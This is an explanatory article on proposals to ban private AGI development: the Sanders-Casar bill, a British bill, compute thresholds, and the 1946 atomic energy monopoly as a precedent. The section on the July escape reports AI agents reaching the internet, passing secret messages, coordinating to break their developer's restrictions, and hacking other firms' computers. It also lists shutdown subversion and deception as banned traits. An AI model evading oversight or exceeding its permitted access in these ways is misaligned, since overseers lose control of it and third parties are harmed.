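# State versus private control of advanced AI development if private AGI work is restricted

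## What a ban on private AGI work would restrict, and who could build instead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A few companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and several lawmakers and researchers want to stop them. Some of their proposals would ban the work for everyone, including governments. Others would move it to a government agency, an international laboratory or companies under a government's control. A ban on private AGI work could therefore prevent AGI from being built, or let a state develop it without domestic competitors.

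### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term AGI in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, without knowing of earlier work by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which recounts this history, says the field still lacks a clear way to measure how close it is. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts a system as AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test adapts the batteries that psychologists use on people and gives ten abilities equal weight. AI systems from 2024 and 2025 did not pass. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, this kind of test requires a system to match people across all the abilities tested, and those systems combined wide knowledge with serious gaps, notably in long-term memory.

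OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Whether Astra qualifies depends partly on whether one weak ability disqualifies a system, which a legislature has to decide before it can order any company to stop AGI work.

On the day of Astra's release, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, defines it more broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition includes what most writers call AGI, meaning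 AI that matches people. It could also include weaker systems, because a broad range is less than the full range. A model with a poor memory, for example, could fail the well-educated-adult test and still be an illegal superintelligence. An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, seems to set a higher threshold. Its definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills.

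Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building them. Legislators can define it more easily than AGI because they can use a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that the count includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Hawley's bill uses the same number. A company can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it begins, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists.

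A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated as models grow. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Our World in Data puts Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times California's threshold. About half of the notable models in the same database have no computation figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a threshold works only if developers have to report. SB 53 makes some allowance for growth by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and letting it recommend changes, according to The National Law Review.

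### Who builds frontier AI, and what it costs

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power the leading developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The median estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain because the margins are wide (DeepMind's estimate ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million). China's six leading AI firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

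OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to build AGI could in principle rent from the same companies and start without owning a data center.

A government developing advanced AI would need a great deal of money. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If the government built its own data centers, a typical one-gigawatt site would cost $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and building that much capacity at the same price would cost roughly $72 billion.

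Training the finished model takes only a small share of the computing used in AI research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. A government that took over this work and budgeted only for a final training run would have about a tenth of the computing it needed. If it inherited the companies' staff and notes, it could skip many of the experiments because it would already know what works.

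Customers pay for much of the companies' work. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in a single quarter, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026), though the company still made an operating loss and disclosed close to $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. A state laboratory with nothing to sell would have to rely entirely on taxes or borrowing.

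### Three kinds of restriction

A universal ban applies to everyone, including the government. A private-only ban applies to companies and individuals but lets the state, or a body it names, build AGI. A pause or a licensing requirement stops developers only until they meet a condition.

A hypothetical company plans a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations for autumn 2027. That is about four times the estimate for Astra, or one more year of growth at the usual pace. The company has rented the chips and hired the engineers, and it expects the model to match people at most office work.

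Under a universal ban, the company cancels the run, and any ministry, army or public university with similar plans does the same. Inspectors need access to government data centers as well as commercial ones. The chips can still run older models or do other work.

A private-only ban would also force the company to cancel its training run, but a government agency could take over the lease on the chips, offer the engineers jobs and start the same run the following week. The model would be just as capable and just as hard to control, but the government would hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decide how to use it.

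Under a licensing system, the company files its safety case, waits for approval, trains the model and sells it. Hawley's bill conditionally prohibits deployment, meaning release outside the developer's custody, but not training. The company could run its computers as planned if it joined a Department of Energy testing program and handed over code, data or weights on request. The fine for refusing starts at $1 million a day. Anthropic spends around $110 million a day on compute, so a court would have to set the fine well above the minimum to affect a developer of that size.

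A pause can also become a ban through inaction. Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules in place. If Congress never staffed that regulator, the company in the example would wait indefinitely.

### The possible successors

If private developers stop, there are five candidates to take their place.

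A universal ban that works would leave no one building AGI. If only private work is banned, a national agency could build it, with its own employees doing the research. A government could also own and pay for a laboratory that a contractor, either a company or a university, runs, as at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Several states could found an international laboratory together, like CERN, the European particle physics center. Or the existing companies could continue under public control, with a government holding shares, board seats or a veto over what they train and release.

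Private and state development can overlap. A ban that applies only to private work would have to specify whether a company building AGI under a government contract counts as private, because that would determine whether its engineers were breaking the law. A country might also combine its developers into a single government-led national project, which could be an agency, a contractor-operated laboratory or a merged company.

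Researchers disagree about how much it matters who would build AGI in place of private companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, compares the risks of several futures. It rates lightly regulated private development as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium risk for war and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. Under a US national project, the misuse rating falls to low because fewer people get access to dangerous models, but the ratings for war and entrenchment rise to high. Loss of control stays high. On this view, a ban on private work alone would trade some risks for others without reducing the most serious one, loss of control, which only a halt would bring down to low.

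These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and they depend on the assumption that the government running the project is racing other countries for dominance. A state monopoly that had no rivals, or had agreed limits with them, might deserve a different score. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

### Forbidding, funding and building

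Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of companies or their assets. In soft nationalization, the state gains control through contracts, licenses, orders or shares without taking the companies over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats ownership as the extreme form of state control and argues that what matters most is who holds the models, who decides on their release and who has the final say on their use. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over this final say in early 2026, in a dispute about which military uses the company could refuse.

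Control of either kind is different from state capacity, a government's practical ability to do a task, which depends on its skilled staff, money, equipment, legal powers and competence. A government can seize a laboratory and then lose its best researchers to resignation. Staff are also a large expense. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, with $2.9 billion spent on staff, $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for running its models. Few civil service pay scales could support that level of spending on staff.

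A ban on private AGI work would not itself authorize or fund anyone else to build AGI. In the United States, authorization and funding usually take separate acts of Congress. If the government wanted the companies' chips or model weights, it would also need a legal power to take them, and the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

California's SB 53 places duties on frontier developers and creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The developers' duties apply whether or not the cluster is built. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the Legislature funds them, and the consortium dissolves once it delivers its report.

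The federal bills have the same gap. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. These are regulatory tasks, and their summary contains no plan for a public developer. Hawley's bill would have the Department of Energy draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", and recommend any new agency or extra funding. Congress would then have to legislate again. When Congress gave the government a monopoly on atomic energy in 1946, the government already had working plants and laboratories from the Manhattan Project. By contrast, the five AI developers in Epoch AI's estimates are all private.

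### Five questions for any arrangement

Anyone who drafts a law to end private AGI work, or wants to judge one, has five things to settle.

1. Who may build? The law can name an agency, a laboratory or a set of companies, or it can rule out everyone. If it leaves the point open, the government may conclude that the ban does not apply to itself.

2. Who appoints the people who decide? Somebody has to choose what to train, when to abandon a run and who may use the result. A president who can dismiss the head of an agency at will has a different kind of power over AGI from a council of member states that elects a laboratory's director, or from shareholders who elect a board.

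3. What resources does the state need? The companies' accounts give a rough scale of tens of billions of dollars a year for each leading developer, and rising. The answer also depends on whether the state wants to stay at the frontier against foreign rivals or only to do research at a pace of its own choosing.

4. Who oversees the builder? A regulator can fine a company or shut it down. It has a harder time with a sister agency that answers to the same president and can classify its work as secret. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the ways a national project could fail, and outside oversight by courts, legislators or foreign inspectors is the main guard against them.

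5. What private work remains? In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and training on one side and serving its roughly one billion users on the other. A ban on new training runs would leave the second half in business. A ban on any system that matches people across "a broad range" of tasks might close that half too, if a court found that models already on sale met the description.

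## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the British bill of 2026

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026, three weeks after they announced it. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and license companies once the pause ends. The permanent ban might also apply to the government, depending on how a court interprets the word "person". In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim.

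### The definition of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The first part of the introduced definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that only equals people, which is AGI in the usual sense, no longer meets this part. The second part covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people.

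Both parts are hard to apply. A regulator would have to list the domains and choose which people to compare a system with before deciding whether it beats them in "most" domains. Suppose the regulator used the ten abilities from *A Definition of AGI* and compared the system with a well-educated adult. A system that was better than the adult at six abilities and much worse at the other four would fail the AGI test, which requires a match on all ten, but it would still count as superintelligent under the bill, because six is most of ten. If the regulator compared it with the best human experts instead, the same system might be legal.

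Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser skills such as hacking and persuasion. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft such laws, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct and treats each one as a choice that can greatly affect a law's scope, its enforcement and which institution has authority.

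### The six precursor traits

The bill's second prohibition is easier to test and much broader. It concerns any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence, as Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November. The bill names six such traits. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and using a system only inside the company counts as deploying it.

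The first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. According to the sponsors' first announcement, the ability to subvert shutdown commands would also put a system under the ban.

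A developer can test for these abilities, but a court would need a threshold for each. A chatbot that writes a convincing lie on request has some capacity to deceive, and a coding assistant that edits its own settings file modifies its own functions in a trivial sense. If any amount counts, the precursor rule would ban most of the leading models long before any of them outperform people in most domains.

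The word "possess" extends the ban beyond developers. Some companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download. If one of those models turned out to have a listed trait, a university with a copy on its server would possess a banned system, even if nobody there had trained or changed it.

### The pause and the charters

The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, whereas the permanent ban depends on what a system can do. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher, and Astra's estimated training computation is about 94 times higher. If training computation grows at its usual rate of 4.3-fold a year, a model at the bill's threshold is about three years behind Astra, so the pause would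 stop companies from repeating work they finished some time ago. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and models below the threshold would indeed be exempt from the pause.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Staffing it could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, opened within months because it took over 22 existing agencies with their employees. An AI department would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the civil service does. The Senate could also prolong the pause without a vote on AI policy by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a president could do the same by leaving its posts empty.

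After the pause, no company could build or sell advanced AI without a charter from the department. A chartered company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

The hypothetical company's planned run of 4 × 10^27 operations would be 400 times the threshold, so the company would stop work on the day the bill became law. Once the department opened, it could apply for a charter, file its plan and start training. If the finished model turned out to greatly accelerate AI research, the company would possess a banned system, and approval of the plan might not protect it. The department's duties include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the engineers might be able to save a weaker version. Otherwise the company would lose the money it spent on the run. A charter would therefore be useful mainly to developers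 of large systems with none of the listed traits, and there may be few such systems.

### Who would make the decisions

The department would write the rules, grant the charters and approve releases. Its head would sit in the cabinet. Presidents nominate cabinet secretaries, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them at will.

An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. Under the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act, such boards generally only advise unless a statute or the president gives them more power. If the board concluded that a model was superintelligent and the secretary disagreed, the secretary's view would normally prevail. The board's independence would depend on who appoints its members and who can remove them. Choosing members would also be awkward, since many of the people who know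 frontier systems best work for the companies that build them.

A secretary's judgment about what counts as superintelligence would also reflect the president's wishes. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." A secretary serving a president with that aim could read "most domains" strictly and find that no American system qualified, while one serving a president elected on a promise to stop AI could use the same text to close much of the industry.

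Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution or the loss of the right to do business. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so an engineer who started a large training run knowing that the model might learn to hack could risk prosecution.

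### Whether the ban would bind the government

The bill forbids acts by a "person". American courts usually presume that this word excludes the federal government, including agencies such as the Department of Energy, unless the text or context of a law shows that Congress meant to include it. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* in 2019. Return Mail, which held a patent on handling undeliverable mail, had accused the Postal Service of using its invention. The Postal Service asked the patent office to cancel the patent, through a procedure that Congress had opened to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The Court ruled, six to three, that a federal agency could not use the procedure. Congress's general definition of "person" for federal statutes lists individuals, companies and associations, but not governments.

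Congress can easily avoid the presumption by defining "person" to include the government. The Clean Air Act's definition includes any agency, department or instrumentality of the United States, and its officers and employees. A superintelligence law with the same wording would be a universal ban. If the law left "person" undefined, the courts would have to decide whether it applied to the government, and the presumption would favor the government.

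Opponents of a government project would still have good arguments. The bill would make it national policy to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world, which makes little sense if the US government may build it. They could also cite *Nardone v. United States* (1937), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on wiretapping by any "person" covered federal agents. The government's lawyers would reply that an agency can't be imprisoned, and that the bill's charters and corporate death penalty are designed for companies. The sponsors' summary uses the wider phrase "person or entity", but a court could also read "entity" as covering only private bodies.

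If the government won that argument, S. 5493 would work as a private-only ban. A president who wanted to be first to superintelligence could order the Pentagon or the Department of Energy to pursue it, as long as Congress funded the work. The president would have trouble staffing it, however, because contractors are persons under any definition, and a company or university runs most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Unless an exemption covered contractors, the government would have to hire researchers as its own employees and train the models itself. It also could not buy a system with a precursor trait from a private developer, who could not lawfully make one.

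A ban that clearly bound the government would still need someone to enforce it, and federal prosecutors have little practice in prosecuting other departments.

### The July escape and the calls to slow down

The sponsors' case for acting quickly depends largely on incidents in the summer of 2026. The most serious happened at OpenAI in July. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and coordinated to break OpenAI's restrictions on them. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies' computers.

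The senator's office chose the most alarming excerpts, and a strange message is weak evidence of what an agent will do. The two-week delay is more useful evidence because it concerns the company's supervision and can be interpreted without a theory about the agents' motives. It is also relevant to a public laboratory, since a government that took over the same agents with the same monitoring tools would have been equally slow to notice.

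The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause the scaling of its models or delay their release if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. Sanders's office argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Under a voluntary promise, the developer decides when its own safeguards have failed while its competitors are still training.

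Some company leaders asked for slower development themselves, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day the bill was introduced, technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act. According to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026), Trump's resistance to more government oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

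A few days later, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, and in urging governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

Companies and people can support government oversight without supporting this bill, whose backers inside the industry were individual employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory American pause without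 an international agreement. Chief executives would find a slowdown that binds every competitor much more attractive than one that binds only American companies.

### Objections to the ban

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would criminalize AI already in use. He cites the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are precursor traits. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI support him on the first. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff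 days.

A defender of the bill could reply that completing tasks is different from automating "the process" of research, the phrase in the text. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, draws this kind of distinction. He argues that people will keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, so even complete automation of tasks would leave a human bottleneck. He points to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. On this reading, some current models would not "automate" research, but the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" it, and hacking is a separate trait in the bill. Schlangen is probably right that the text reaches leading models. The sponsors can answer that they mean to stop models that escaped and broke into other companies' computers. That position is coherent, but it makes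 the bill a ban on many of today's most advanced models as well as on future superintelligence.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects for different reasons. A cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He could accept a pause, even one of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI, which he calls too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks that the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI abilities, that authoritarians could exploit loose rules, and that the proposal neglects the harm AI already does. He wrote on September 3, before the text was available, so he was criticizing the looser "match or exceed" definition, but his objection to a permanent ban applies equally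 to the introduced version.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre would let developers build systems that combine greater intelligence, generality and autonomy only after they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can align, control and oversee them. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and models well below the frontier. A company would have a reason to pay for safety research, since success would allow it to build the product. Under S. 5493, the company would also need a new act of Congress.

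The two approaches might have the same effect in the short run, because Aguirre's rule stops the same training runs as a ban if no developer can give high assurance. But once a method of control exists, the independent authority could approve a system without asking Congress, so how it is appointed and how well it resists pressure matter far more. Under a permanent ban, a regulator captured by industry could still misread the definition, but it could not openly license superintelligence.

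The sponsors answer the charge of unilateralism by saying that the bill would tell the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, though treaties to end superintelligence work everywhere raise separate difficulties. Casar also rejects leaving the matter to companies until other countries agree. He said that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a good case for regulating at home, but it does not address what foreign developers would do during an American pause. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are, and Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A large lead gives Washington some time to negotiate, but it does not justify continuing a ban after negotiations fail.

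The ban would also delay benefits. GovAI, a research organization, expects that an intelligence explosion could bring AI's benefits much sooner, along with urgent problems of oversight and control. Casar says he is excited about "medical breakthroughs" and that other AI work would continue. How well that answers the concern depends on whether narrow tools are enough for such breakthroughs. A program that predicts how a drug binds to a protein may need none of the listed traits, but a general system that designs experiments and writes its own software is more likely to have several.

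Other critics want milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". On September 3, the day of the announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore them.

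### Casar's narrower bill on self-improving AI

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. The day before, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

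In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to stop unchecked self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He called it a priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how the bill would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen found that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so it gives a drafter little help.

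Narayanan's distinctions suggest that a definition might cover closed loops, in which AI runs the whole research process without people. He thinks that people can keep control of AI research without approving every task, as long as they intervene at enough points in the process. A closed loop could end that control. He considers it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or a compute threshold. A law could, for instance, require a named employee to approve each new training run and each change to its goals. Inspectors could check the records without deciding whether a model was smarter than people.

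Such a law would be easy to weaken in practice, because an employee could satisfy it by approving a hundred AI-written proposals a day without understanding them or having any real control. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to work that way. Still, a narrow bill would allow today's models to stay on sale and let private companies keep building, with a limit on how they do it, so no public developer would be needed to replace them. Sanders has pursued public ownership separately, through a plan for a wealth fund financed by a tax on AI companies' stock.

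S. 5493 had not become law by December 2026. It was unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed lapse with it. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, and could change the definition, the precursor list or the meaning of "person".

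### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and beyond. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent systems, wrote the draft. Sanders and Casar also want to stop the technology at home and abroad. Britain has less power to do so because most leading developers are American. A British law could directly restrict Google DeepMind's work in London, but it could not stop Google from moving a training run to another country.

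British courts apply a presumption like the one in *Return Mail*. An act of Parliament binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. In 2017 a prisoner named Paul Black asked the UK Supreme Court to enforce the ban on smoking in enclosed public places inside state prisons. The court held that the ban did not bind the Crown and so did not apply there, although the smoke posed the same health risk as elsewhere. A British superintelligence ban would need a clause binding the Crown if Parliament wanted it to cover a military laboratory.

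Sobel introduced his proposal as a private member's bill, which is a bill from an individual MP instead of the government. Such bills very rarely become law. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and a bill without its support can run out of time before MPs vote on it. Sobel's bill had not become law by December 2026 either.

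## The US government's monopoly on atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the U.S. Congress banned private production of the material for atomic bombs, gave a new federal agency ownership of the plants, and told the agency to continue the work. The Act is the closest American precedent for a ban that applies only to private developers, though neither Sanders and Casar's bill nor Sobel's names a public developer to take over from the AI companies. In 1954, Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear reactors but kept the government's monopoly on weapons.

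### What the Act took from private hands

The ban centered on fissionable material, meaning plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else that the new Atomic Energy Commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. A bomb needs kilograms of it, and in 1946 only enormous plants could make that much. The Act gave the Commission title to all fissionable material in the country, including any made later, and required the government to compensate anyone who already owned some. Starting sixty days after the law took effect, nobody could import or export the material, help to produce it abroad, or possess it without permission.

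The Commission also became the sole owner of the plants, except for research equipment that it judged unable to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Like a compute threshold, this rule depended on what a facility could produce, so inspectors did not have to determine the owner's intent.

Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and promised to compensate the patent holders. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to send the Commission a full description, usually within 60 days.

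The controls on information went furthest. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition covered data produced by anyone, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at a university, without government money, would have held restricted data as soon as the calculation was finished. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

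Some private work remained legal. Companies could mine uranium but needed a license to transfer the mined ore. The Commission had to supply researchers with enough material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a bomb. It could also supply doctors. Commercial uses needed a license, which the Commission could not issue until it had reported on that use to Congress and 90 days of the session had then passed.

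The 1946 Act's ban also applied to government agencies, a point that S. 5493 leaves open. The Act defined "person" to include the United States and its agencies, and exempted only the Commission and its staff. The Army had built the first atomic bombs, but it could not make another without authorization. The ban therefore left the country with a single builder, whereas a law exempting the whole government would have let the Army, Navy and Air Force compete.

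### Who ran the Commission and who watched it

The president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent. After a transitional period, they served staggered five-year terms, and the Act let the president remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The cabinet secretary in Sanders and Casar's plan would have much less protection from removal. President Harry Truman chose five civilians, of whom only Robert Bacher was a physicist. The chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company.

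A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, also appointed by the president, gave the commissioners technical advice. Its first members included Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, along with a Du Pont chemist and the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company. They elected Oppenheimer chairman. The committee had to meet at least four times a year, and its advice was not binding on the Commission.

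Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". A separate committee of officers represented the armed forces. If this committee objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the Navy, and either secretary could take the dispute to the president.

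The president also kept the main decisions. At least once a year he set how much fissionable material the Commission would produce, and it could work on weapons only with his express consent. The commissioners' secure terms gave them some independence in running the program but little in setting its purpose.

The handover took five months. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946, and named the commissioners in late October. They first met on November 13 and spent two weeks visiting the sites while the Army kept running them. At midnight on December 31 the Commission took over the Manhattan District, the Army's wartime organization. It told everyone to continue as before and made the Army's district engineer its acting deputy general manager, and production did not stop. An agency that had to hire its own scientists and build its own plants could not have started so quickly.

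### Contractors did most of the work

Just before the transfer, the Manhattan District directly employed more than 5,000 people, military and civilian, while its contractors employed more than 50,000 to operate the installations, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's first report to Congress (1947). General Electric ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals ran uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

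The government had a monopoly on ownership and control, but private organizations supplied most of the labor and much of the management. The Act explicitly allowed this, provided the contractors worked in plants the Commission owned. A General Electric engineer could lawfully make plutonium at Hanford, but making it in a General Electric factory would have been a crime.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) said that keeping the contractors was probably its "most important administrative decision". Replacing them with government employees might have slowed or stopped production, a risk it considered too grave. It reconsidered direct government operation for several new projects, and each time concluded that an experienced company would be faster and more efficient. The Commission was defending its own practice, and it never tested this conclusion by running a comparable plant with its own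 staff. Its fear of an interruption was reasonable, though, and would apply equally to a government that took over an AI company and tried to make its engineers civil servants.

The Commission reimbursed contractors for the costs of running plants and laboratories, and sometimes added an agreed fee. It prohibited fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded contractors for spending more. Companies that produced fissionable material had to file reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules. They could not subcontract the work without permission.

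The FBI also had to investigate everyone who needed access to restricted data, about 200,000 people between January 1947 and the end of 1950. The Commission reviewed some 2,300 of these cases further, and about 1,600 of those people left or failed to get clearance. They were less than 1% of everyone investigated, but this figure excludes people who stayed away because of the investigation. An AI project would probably lose a larger share of its staff to clearance requirements, since the leading companies recruit many researchers from abroad.

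For research, the Commission developed the national laboratory, a model the Department of Energy still uses. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, describes a plan in which the government would supply and own the buildings and equipment, while nearby universities supplied the scientists and the leadership. The University of Chicago, for example, administered Argonne National Laboratory with a board drawn from 25 midwestern universities and research institutions. The universities could not be sure the arrangement would last, and in 1947 they heard rumors of a central laboratory staffed by government scientists.

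Contracting also gave some companies an advantage over others. Because the information was secret, a company could learn the technology only by working for the government. The Commission acknowledged the problem and tried to bring in more companies. It also thought contracting helped prepare for an end to the monopoly, since the companies that ran its plants would know how to build their own.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

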